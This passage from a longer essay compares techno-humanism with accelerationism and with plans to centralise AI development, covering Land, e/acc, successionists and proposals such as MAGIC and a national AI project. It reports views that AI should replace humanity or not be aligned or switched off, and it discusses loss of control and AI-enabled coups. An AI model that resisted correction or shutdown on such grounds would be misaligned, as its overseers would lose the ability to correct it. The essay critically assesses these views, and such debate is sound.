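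Agents have arranged introductions that people accepted, drafted statements that groups liked and completed small sales. In each case, refusing left people little worse off. If an agent at Anthropic turned down an offer for the ping-pong balls, their owner kept them. But if agents fail to reach a deal over a noisy party, the family next door still has to live with the noise. No trial had agents price harm between strangers or had dozens of households agree on one price.

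The trials didn't test enforcement either. Anthropic had promised its employees that the exchanges would take place, and it adjusted everyone's gift card afterwards. A seller who kept his snowboard would have had to explain himself to a colleague. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a stranger breaks an agreement made through agents, for example by accepting money to keep the evening quiet and then holding a party.

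The problem of people exaggerating what they would accept is also unsolved. In Anthropic's trial, people who wanted their agents to bargain hard had set asking prices about $26 higher than other people's, and the items they sold went for about $6 more. Anthropic attributes nearly all of the difference in sale prices to the asking prices. The trial doesn't show whether these sellers owned better things or profited by exaggerating.

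A future village could test how much more an agent asks for than its user would accept. The organisers could ask a resident for the lowest payment she would accept to have a loudspeaker outside her cabin for an evening, and then draw a price at random. If the price was at least as high as her figure, she would be paid that price and the loudspeaker would be used. Otherwise she would have a quiet night. Her figure affects whether there is a deal but not how much she receives, so she has no reason to exaggerate. On another evening, her agent could negotiate with the loudspeaker's owner, and the organisers could compare the amount it asked for with her figure.

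## How does techno-humanism differ from accelerationism?

Techno-humanists want AI agents to keep working for the people they represent. Some accelerationists want this too, and mainly want it sooner. Others expect AI to take over from humanity, and a few think people should help it do so.

### From Nick Land to Marc Andreessen

In 1994 the English philosopher Nick Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, an admiring but critical essay, explains his reasons. Land thinks capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence, which processes information through markets, corporate plans and engineering methods and runs on human brains only for now. People build machines to serve their own purposes, but Land thinks the machines become the purpose. For example, a shoemaker might buy machines to make the shoes his customers want,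 then end up making whatever keeps the machines busy. When the essay's writer suggested that the system should go on serving human purposes, Land called this "monkey socialism".

Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, also predicts that people will be too slow to deal with accelerationism coherently. Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes Land's closing lines, in which people finally say they have to do something and accelerationism, in its colder forms, "tends to laugh".

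Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is more cheerful. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, it began with a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes it as a counterforce to people who spread distrust of technology. Verdon and another pseudonymous writer set out its ideas that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022).

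Jezos and bayeslord start their argument from physics. Living things survive by capturing free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turning it into less useful forms. They cite the physicist Jeremy England for the idea that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that do this better, and they see evolution, intelligence and capitalism as results of the same tendency. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and they want to follow this "will of the universe" by speeding up the process. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they don't object if the minds that spread to the stars aren't human.

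But a physical tendency isn't a reason to welcome its results. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. Thermodynamics also doesn't show how fast a change will happen, let alone how fast it should. For example, graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly to notice.

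Their case for competition is better. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 10% a year and the other half don't grow. Average growth is 5%, and the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. The average therefore rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, simply because the growing firms make up more of the industry. If a regulator made every firm grow by 5%, the average would stay at 5%.

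Fitness in Fisher's theorem only means how fast something spreads, though. An AI companion that lonely people can't stop talking to would be very fit. The theorem is a reason to allow variety, but it doesn't show that whatever spreads fastest will be good for anyone.

Andreessen's manifesto lists Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", along with Hayek and Adam Smith. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, but he believes the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, since populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else.

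### A tool or a successor?

In the Cosmos Institute essay on pessimism and accelerationism, McCord separates accelerationists who see AI as a tool for human wants from those who see it as something higher than humanity. Andreessen belongs mostly with the first group. He says he takes people as they are and expects change to happen at the margin. McCord reads Andreessen's phrase "technological supermen" as a wish to leave humanity behind. But in that part of his manifesto, Andreessen mainly urges people to get a technical education, learn practical skills and work in teams.

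Jezos and bayeslord are closer to the second group, although they say only "parts of e/acc" are post-humanist. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends them against the charge that they would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter says Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that people in e/acc trust markets to keep AI aligned. The Palladium essay is less charitable and divides accelerationists into naive optimists and "honest extinctionists". When asked how people would control AGI, the optimists often didn't seem curious about the answer. The extinctionists had thought about it and expected humanity to lose.

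The philosopher Vincent Lê thinks today's accelerationists have adopted Land's ideas only in partial, distorted forms. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes Lê's view that Land has no interest in improving human life and thinks people can contribute to the future only by getting out of the way.

Statements from 2026 show that technology leaders haven't settled on a single view. On 1 January, Andreessen's firm reposted the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), which suggests that he still stands by the manifesto. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with a 2017 blog post, in which he wrote that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for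 digital intelligence" and then fade away, or merge with the machines, which he preferred. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it.)

On 5 October, Elon Musk used the same image with approval, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity, which is a natural reading but not the only one, since a bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its job.

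### The cost of delay

Techno-humanists agree with much of Andreessen's manifesto. Ngo thinks techno-optimism was the right philosophy for almost all of human history, and that people still underrate both technology and individual liberty. He also shares Andreessen's anger about delay. His best example is the long-delayed malaria vaccine, while Andreessen's is nuclear power. In 1973, President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States never built most of them.

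Andreessen concludes that slowing AI down causes deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". But he counts only the deaths from delay, and regulators can also cause deaths by approving something harmful. The vaccine is also an easier case than AI, because trials could measure how many children it protected and a bad batch would have harmed only the people who received it.

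Whether slowing AI down would save lives overall depends on how much it would reduce the danger. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die every year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths, and slowing it down would postpone this by a year. An extra 60 million people would then die. By a rough calculation, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by eight billion). If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points.

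This counts only people alive today, so it avoids the appeals to humanity's entire future that Ngo distrusts. But nobody knows whether a year's delay would reduce the risk, or by how much.

Ngo also says that people gain little from speed, because on a cosmic scale they have plenty of time. This is a poor answer to someone with cancer who needs a treatment this year. Ngo's case for caution therefore has to rest on the danger of moving fast being greater than the harm of delay.

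### Three cracks and a deeper hole

Ngo sees three "cracks" in techno-optimism, all of which have widened over the last century. The first is war. Machine guns and rapid-firing artillery made the First World War a slaughter, and nuclear weapons could have made the Cold War far worse. He credits its peaceful end partly to individuals such as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The second is exploitation, from the Atlantic slave trade to factory farming. The third is that people have become more vulnerable to reckless or malicious uses of technology, such as engineered viruses.

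Ngo says he would still be a techno-optimist if these were the main problems. Wars have become rarer as countries have grown richer, cheap meat grown without animals could end factory farming, and humanity might keep getting by.

AI that acts on its own values changes his mind. Techno-optimists trust liberty because people who make their own decisions tend to improve the world by human standards. If AI agents make many of the decisions, they will tend to improve it by their own standards, which may differ from human ones.

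His argument exposes a gap in Andreessen's defence of markets. Andreessen points out that a voluntary sale benefits both buyer and seller, but this means a market serves whoever is trading. If AI agents came to own most property and do most of the buying, the market could work perfectly and still produce very little that people want. Land sees the same possibility but doesn't mind it.

Andreessen's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. He says this guarantees high employment no matter how good technology becomes. The principle implies that people would have something to sell, but not that they could live on what they earned. If software can do a clerk's work for $100 a year, few employers will pay a clerk much more than that.

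A techno-optimist could reply that Ngo has given an old position a new name. Andreessen wants machines to serve people, and Crawford has long defended progress on humanist grounds. This is partly true, since Ngo accepts that both sides want the same outcome.

But Andreessen also calls it "undoubtedly true" that technology takes choices away from people as machines decide for them, a concession McCord wouldn't make. He thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for this, but for McCord, abundance can't replace the practice in judgment that people lose.

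### What e/acc leaves out of liberalism

McCord argues that e/acc keeps classical liberalism's faith in markets but drops its moral foundations. Locke and Montesquieu relied on natural rights, individual freedom and limited constitutional government to guide progress. They also believed that all human beings have equal rights and that reason can confirm this. He thinks e/acc's supporters instead treat the techno-capital machine as a self-governing order.

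This criticism fits the *Notes* well. Jezos and bayeslord describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that receive resources when they are useful to civilisation as a whole. A person who is no longer useful has no obvious claim on anything. They imagine "network states", communities with different systems of government that compete for members and capital, where people's protection against bad government is the freedom to leave. That freedom would help an engineer with savings, but not a child or someone too ill to travel. Land goes further and, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, "abhors democracy".

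It is less fair to Andreessen, who supports free speech and liberal democracy and opposes authoritarianism. Growth isn't his only goal, since he argues that abundance leaves room for religion, politics and different ways of life. But he calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and he trusts markets to prevent monopolies. He also lists "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. Taken literally, that would include the insurers who paid engineers to test toasters for fire risk.

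Accelerationists answer that caution invites state control. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators need models simple enough for people to understand, but societies are too complex for such models to predict. They add that a central system has nothing to fall back on if its leaders become corrupt. Techno-humanists mostly accept this. Ngo, for example, thinks people eventually capture or subvert any centralised power.

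However, the argument doesn't support leaving the techno-capital machine to itself. A market needs courts that will enforce a contract against a rich defendant, and constitutional limits restrain governments as well as protect people from one another. The Palladium essay raises a harder problem for McCord. For centuries, people have used laws, bookkeeping and bureaucracy to rely less on personal judgment, and the writer sees AI as continuing this. McCord could answer that citizens can still understand a law, appeal against a ruling and elect someone to change the rules, but that holds only as long as AI doesn't take over those tasks too.

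### Why should people matter more than better minds?

So far, the dispute has mostly been about whether people will lose control, but some people think humanity should give it up. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel calls them "AI successionists". They see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humanity then died out. They think AIs could become morally better than people, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values.

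Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. He also said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The quotations come from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* credits Price with the phrase "cheerful apocalyptics".

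Comparing AI to children supports Sutton's position less than he wants. Parents spend years shaping a child's values, which is what alignment researchers hope to do with AI. The police can also arrest a violent adult, so the comparison leaves room for restraining AI, even if it counts against switching it off.

Jezos and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. But that belief was a mistake about the earth's position, and wanting humanity to survive involves no such mistake. They also argue that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been afraid of its successors. But later species can benefit from an event that earlier ones had no reason to welcome, as mammals did from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

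Another answer is that the new minds may not be better in the ways that matter. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to calling an AI "superhuman" for solving problems faster. She argues that AI systems have no feelings and are "dark inside". Her low opinion of their abilities has dated quickly, but greater ability doesn't show that they are conscious. Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry about this because they expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones, which they call "zombies", though they offer no evidence. If they are wrong, AI could spread through the galaxy with nobody there to enjoy it. If humanity had already died out, nobody could correct the mistake.

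The best humanist answer to successionism appeals to individual rights, and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or on people being superior to it. A surgeon who could save five patients with one healthy man's organs still may not take them, even if all five are better people than he is. If rights work this way, a better mind has no more claim to humanity's place than a better neighbour has to someone's house. This view is close to the equal rights that McCord finds in classical liberalism. A successionist who cares only about the total amount of good will reject it, but would then have to accept that the surgeon may kill the healthy man.

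People can also lose control without anyone violating their right to life. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Jack Despain Zhou, 2026) describes Scott Alexander's argument that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. The argument depends on that benevolence, and people would have to know the superintelligence was benevolent before they gave up the power to correct it. Even if they knew, they would be giving up the self-direction that McCord considers the central human good.

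Some AI developers think such an outcome is unavoidable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but couldn't "see any other option". The Palladium essay warns that people often claim something is inevitable to discourage opposition. But it also advises readers to pursue their own projects and perhaps treat the fate of the species as someone else's problem. Few techno-humanists would accept that advice, since they want people to steer technology together.

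The public seems unconvinced by these futures. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. The poll can't show which future is best, but it suggests that anyone who hands over the world now will do so without most people's consent.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the appeal of successionism psychologically. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and it hurts less if people see replacement by AI as heroic or inevitable. This explanation may be right, but a comforting belief can still be true, and many people find humanism comforting too.

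The term "successionism" also leaves out people who want to be the successors themselves. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject rule by separate AIs but hope to merge with machines or upload their own minds. Torres thinks merging or uploading would also end the human species. The same objection applies to Harari's original techno-humanism, which involves upgrading humans, but less to Ngo's, because he wants people to understand their minds before they alter them.

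### Animals and digital minds

Successionists can accuse humanists of caring only about their own species. The charge is partly fair, because factory farms serve the human end of cheap meat. It applies less to Ngo, who worries about farmed animals, wild animals and artificial minds. "Human ends" can also mean whatever people care about, which may include animals. But then animals are protected only if people care enough, and so far most haven't. A successionist could say that a wiser AI would close the farms immediately. It might, but an AI that could do this against almost everyone's wishes could also impose its views on everything else.

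Digital minds are harder to accommodate. If some AIs become conscious, the argument from equal rights would apply to them as well as to people, and McCord could no longer treat them merely as tools. But rights would be difficult to share with minds that can copy themselves. If a digital citizen and each of its copies made one new copy every day, they would outvote a town of 10,000 people within two weeks. The town could protect digital minds without letting them vote, as it does with children, but children are excluded only until they grow up.

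## How does techno-humanism differ from plans to centralise AI capability?

Techno-humanists and accelerationists both distrust central control. But many people who fear that AI will escape control or start a war want one body, or very few, to build the most powerful systems. Most of them also want AI to serve people, so they disagree with techno-humanists mainly about how to achieve this. They propose four quite different arrangements, and an argument for one can count against another.

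### One decision-maker for the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced. It could leave people to live as they liked and act only to guarantee their security.

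Bostrom's best argument for having a singleton is that any singleton could solve global coordination problems. Two countries in an arms race may both want to stop, but neither can safely stop unless the other does. A singleton could make both stop. It could also keep one group from using a technological lead to take everything for itself.

Bostrom also gives the main objection, that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many goes wrong, its people can emigrate, and other states can overtake it, invade it or inspire its citizens to reform it. If a singleton went wrong, nobody outside it could help, and surveillance might let it last forever. A good singleton might preserve a variety of societies as insurance, but nobody could force it to.

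McCord writes that Bostrom predicts and recommends such a sovereign, but the 2005 note supports only the prediction. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because people have organised themselves in ever larger groups since hunter-gatherer times, but he says it could be good, bad or neutral.

### A national project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will bring the leading AI companies into a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb. The government wouldn't have to own the companies. They could work for it as contractors, as Boeing does when it builds military aircraft, and later sell civilian products.

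His best argument is about who would command a superintelligence. If it were the most powerful weapon in the world, a company's chief executive might be able to overthrow the government with it. Constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the AI companies' own arrangements failed their first test. (In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but staff threatened to leave and he soon returned.)

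Aschenbrenner also doubts that a private company could keep out Chinese spies, who would only need to copy a model's files to have the superintelligence. He thinks a single project could be more careful, too. If five companies are competing, one that pauses for three months to fix a safety problem may lose its lead, whereas a project combining all five could use three months of its lead over China to fix it.

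He describes his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation and admits that the government might not be competent. But he also calls the project the only sane option.

### One multinational developer

Other proposals, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would have countries build advanced AI together. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the name covers several ideas, including a shared supply of computers for researchers. The paper also explains why a single developer might be safer. If every additional developer brings a large risk of accident or theft, it may be cheaper to secure one institution well than ten.

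*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one institution a worldwide monopoly on training the largest AI models. Member countries would forbid anyone else to train a model using more than about 10²⁴ calculations. Cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use, so they could stop training runs above that limit. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that didn't comply.

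MAGIC's researchers would work in an isolated, heavily guarded facility, perhaps in Singapore. They would begin by trying to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more powerful models. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments. *Taking control* (2023) makes a similar proposal and argues that a global limit on computing would let the consortium do its research without racing anyone.

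The best feature of an AI monopoly is that it could stop without handing the lead to a rival. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a central project measure how hard alignment is, set targets for progress, and halt if it falls behind. But the people deciding whether to halt would have spent years and enormous sums on the project, and few outside experts would know enough to contradict them.

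Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They also expect computing power to become a poorer guide to a model's abilities as methods grow more efficient, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering its computing limit, bringing more and more ordinary research under its control. They don't address whether governments would agree to the plan.

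Techno-humanists could accept a milder proposal from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), because it would add a centre of expertise without closing any others. Countries would fund a large joint laboratory for safety research, and AI companies would give it access to their models.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that most of the benefit of such a project comes from it being the only developer of AGI and keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. His model is Intelsat, an international organisation founded to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the atomic bomb project because people will probably use AGI mostly for business,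 rather than for science or war.

### A few firms

Leaving control of AI with a few companies needs no new institution, because they already hold the strongest systems and decide who can use them. A government can inspect five developers more easily than five thousand, and rival companies, unlike a monopoly's staff, have a reason to expose one another's mistakes.

Company leaders have described good futures that could come from this arrangement. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He hoped it would achieve decades of medical progress in a few years. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

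Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI division, called for "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant extremely capable AI that serves people, works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and stays within limits. This is close to what techno-humanists want from an AI system, but it describes how the system behaves without specifying who owns it. A company could build a humanist superintelligence and still decide alone who could use it.

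### Would centralising end the race?

A national project would end the race between American companies, but it could speed up the one between countries. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that if America tries to win this way, it might lose, the race might cause a war, or everyone might lose control of AI.

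Rendall and colleagues argue that countries' uncertainty about each other's AI could lead to war. A country can't count its rival's AI capability as it can missiles, so both sides may believe they would win. One side might also strike first if it feared, even mistakenly, that the other's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so an American project meant to win such a race could start one.

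Aschenbrenner would reply that other countries will build superintelligence anyway, and that he wants to offer its peaceful benefits to countries that don't. But those countries would have to trust one that had just gained an overwhelming advantage over them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that a national project could become the world's government in practice if it was the first to build AGI and AI improved itself fast enough. People who had supported the project for national defence would then have helped to create a singleton.

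A consortium that included both America and China would avoid this, but each would have to give up the hope of winning. The two countries whose membership matters most would therefore have the strongest reason to stay out. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers only the choice between one Western project and several. It concludes that the better choice is very unclear, but tentatively opposes a single project because that would concentrate power.

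### The case against a centre

Techno-humanists take from Hayek the objection that central control loses local knowledge. This objection is weaker against plans to centralise AI than it was against a planned economy. Aschenbrenner would leave civilian uses to private companies, and MAGIC would let other developers build narrow AI systems for particular jobs, so a hospital could still choose its own tools. The objection becomes stronger if general models end up doing most of the work, because the body that controls those models would then also control which tools hospitals can choose from.

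A more serious problem is that centralised AI is easier to capture. Someone who wants to control AI in a decentralised world has to win over many companies and governments, but with a single project they only have to take over that project. Aschenbrenner answers that democracies have kept nuclear weapons under control by centralising them. But a government that wants to use its army against its own people needs soldiers who will obey. Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive could carry out a coup without the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. By the same reasoning, a president with that AI wouldn't need soldiers to use force against the public.

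Secrecy makes capture harder to notice. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice-president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate approve the new project's leaders. That would help, but senators would have to judge work that almost nobody was allowed to see.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by O'Sullivan, argues that a kind of capture has already happened. When companies warn of a dangerous superintelligence, he argues, they present themselves as the only ones who can protect everyone from it, and draw attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He sees the dispute over Altman as proof that money decides who is in charge. He concludes from the failure of company governance that the public should have more say over what companies build, whereas Aschenbrenner uses it to argue for state control. O'Sullivan is right that the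 warnings can benefit the companies, but they can also be true, so his argument doesn't show how large the danger is.

Relying on one developer also creates a single point of failure. Everyone would be exposed to the same hidden flaws in its model, like the ten schools with the same AI tutor, and researchers would have no independently trained model to compare it with.

### Comfortable dependence

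McCord's most distinctive objection applies even if the centre is wise and kind. In the Cosmos Institute essay on pessimism and accelerationism, he imagines a central AI that administers people's needs so smoothly that they have no reason to use their freedom. In time, they might not notice that large questions remained about how to live.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, reaches a similar view on political grounds. His essay *All Watched Over* (July 2026) takes its title from the same 1967 Richard Brautigan poem as Amodei's. Amodei had suggested, with considerable uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people based on what the systems thought made sense to reward. Barak thinks this would make AI a parent and people its children, and that such a parent looks a lot like a benevolent dictator.

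He contrasts this with the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who loved the same poem. They disliked IBM's giant computers and wanted small, cheap ones that anyone could own, and their movement led to the personal computer. Barak admits that AI is heading the other way, since more intelligence takes more chips, data and electricity. He also expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, but he denies that this settles who should govern, because people and legislators can still choose to give up some efficiency or safety for freedom.

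Barak concludes that "no one entity should be in charge", whether it is a government, a careful company or a well-aligned AI. He thinks training an AI to have a good character is worthwhile but can't replace democracy. America has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, and few of its presidents were saints. Barak works on AI safety and takes the risks seriously, but he notes that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms. In the McCarthy era, for example, there really were Soviet spies, but people still came to regret what the government did to catch them.

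He also warns against centralising now in the hope of sharing power later. Violent revolutions often lead to authoritarian governments, and he thinks that centralised means may likewise fail to produce a decentralised future. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects ordinary competition to return once the danger has passed. But Barak says little about how to spread power when each new model needs a larger data centre. (He wrote the essay after a conversation with Altman, though he says the views are his own.)

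People could become as comfortably dependent on ten competing assistants as on one central system, just as Bi's friend relies on ChatGPT. But someone who tired of one assistant could try another, or could meet people who lived differently and consider joining them. If a single system looked after everyone, there would be no such alternatives.

### Could AI do what Hayek thought impossible?

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) pose the strongest challenge to decentralisation, though their own conclusion worries them. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* argues that AI can collect and process much of the knowledge that only people on the spot used to have. If so, one of the main reasons for leaving decisions to those people disappears.

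The model is about who should own the equipment in a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain of two cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can spell out that effort in advance. Afterwards, everyone bargains over the proceeds. A manager who owns her ovens has a good reason to make the effort, because she can carry on alone if the bargaining fails. The advantage of headquarters owning all the ovens is that it can coordinate the cafés.

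Let *λ* be the factor by which joint control multiplies the return on a manager's effort. Let *α* be the share of her ordinary return from working with headquarters that she could earn without it. The bargaining rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager and headquarters can produce together and 1/2 to what she can produce alone. (The remaining 1/3 goes to what all three can produce, which is the same whoever owns the ovens.) Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to

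*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If she could earn 20% alone, for example, joint control must raise the return on her effort by more than 60%. Headquarters always works harder when it owns the ovens, so central ownership can be better even when the gain is smaller.

Now suppose a manager can't pass on what she knows about her neighbourhood, and her ovens are useless without that knowledge. If headquarters owns the ovens, it gains nothing and she can no longer carry on alone. Local ownership is always better in this case, which is Hayek's argument in mathematical form.

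AI can undo that result by turning her knowledge into data. It can search records that nobody had time to read, learn an expert's unspoken habits from recordings of the expert at work, and find patterns that no person would spot. If a model can predict from sales data that her customers want peppermint ice cream, headquarters no longer depends on her for that knowledge, and the earlier condition applies again.

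Headquarters must also be able to use all this information. With *N* cafés, of which it can coordinate only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

The table shows the result for 100 cafés whose managers could each earn 20% alone. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Cafés that headquarters can coordinate | Joint control must multiply the return on effort by more than |
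|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

A headquarters that could keep track of only ten cafés would need an implausibly large gain from coordination, but if AI lets it keep track of all of them, a gain of just over 20% is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, industries with fewer competitors, and local managers with less freedom. Their early evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples, and its co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales grew from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Studies also find that firms that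 invest more in information technology grow larger.

These facts fit the model, but they don't show how much of the change technology caused, because private equity firms were also buying up small businesses over the same years. There is little evidence on AI itself. When Anthropic let an AI model make the main decisions for a small online shop, the shop failed to make a profit.

### What remains of the argument for decentralising

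Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss limits to their argument. AI has little data on rare events, and some decisions can't wait for instructions from a distant centre. A message to Mars and back can take more than 20 minutes, so a rover has to steer itself. People may also insist on a human judge even if a machine would do just as well. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking part of the economy.

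Techno-humanists can add that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A café owner may only learn that her customers like a new soup by putting it on the menu. The headquarters of a café chain could order the same trial, but managers who gain nothing from new ideas will probably suggest fewer. The same is true of values. The patient who chose monitoring over surgery discovered how much his choir mattered to him while he was deciding, so an AI couldn't have found it in his records. When Habermolt's agents wrote opinions from their notes on users, many of the opinions were similar.

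People also hide what they know, as homeowners may when they bargain with a developer. AI might work out from an owner's past behaviour the lowest price she would accept, but Barak fears a centre that can do this to everyone.

The model can also predict decentralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if AI also makes headquarters' expertise easy to copy, local owners can use it themselves. An independent café with a good AI system might negotiate with suppliers and plan its stock as well as a chain does. They still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot.

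The examples are also all firms with competitors. If Walmart stocks the wrong goods, its customers can shop elsewhere, and its computers rely on prices that other buyers and sellers help to set. Its success shows that central planning can work within a large company in a market, but not that one planner could do without the market.

The most important reply is that political safety doesn't depend on efficiency. A ruler who was also the judge and the tax collector could act faster than a government with separate branches, but people separate those powers because a ruler may be cruel or mistaken. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that efficiency isn't the only concern. They warn that large firms can lobby governments, and can influence public debate if they run the AI systems through which people get their news. People whose judgment employers no longer need may also invest less in education, which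 would weaken democracy.

This reply preserves the political case for decentralisation, but not always the economic one. Hayek could argue that spreading decisions widely made people both freer and richer. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a society that wants to keep decisions dispersed will sometimes have to accept being poorer. Competition would not keep them dispersed, because central control would often be more profitable, so techno-humanists would have to rely on law more than most of them would like.

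### Sharing power without splintering it

Spreading power can also go too far. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. If a million people each value spending on their own projects a thousand times as much as spending on a shared cause, each person acting alone will spend everything on her own projects. But if they all agree to fund the cause, it receives a million times as much as each could have given alone, and each is a thousand times better off by her own standards.

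Forethought works through a larger example with $100 trillion and ten billion people. Once their basic needs are met, each person values a dollar spent on their own projects as much as five billion dollars spent on the shared good.

| Who holds the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost everything | Nothing |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
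| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

The ruler has nobody to make a deal with, so the shared good gets nothing, as it does when many people can't coordinate. If people coordinate, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, and she values that twice as much as spending the dollar on herself.

However, each person would be even better off if everyone else paid and she didn't. Forethought hoped that superintelligent AI would let people solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. This weakens Krier's proposal, because his agents would make deals easier without removing the temptation to let others pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while letting a government tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for.

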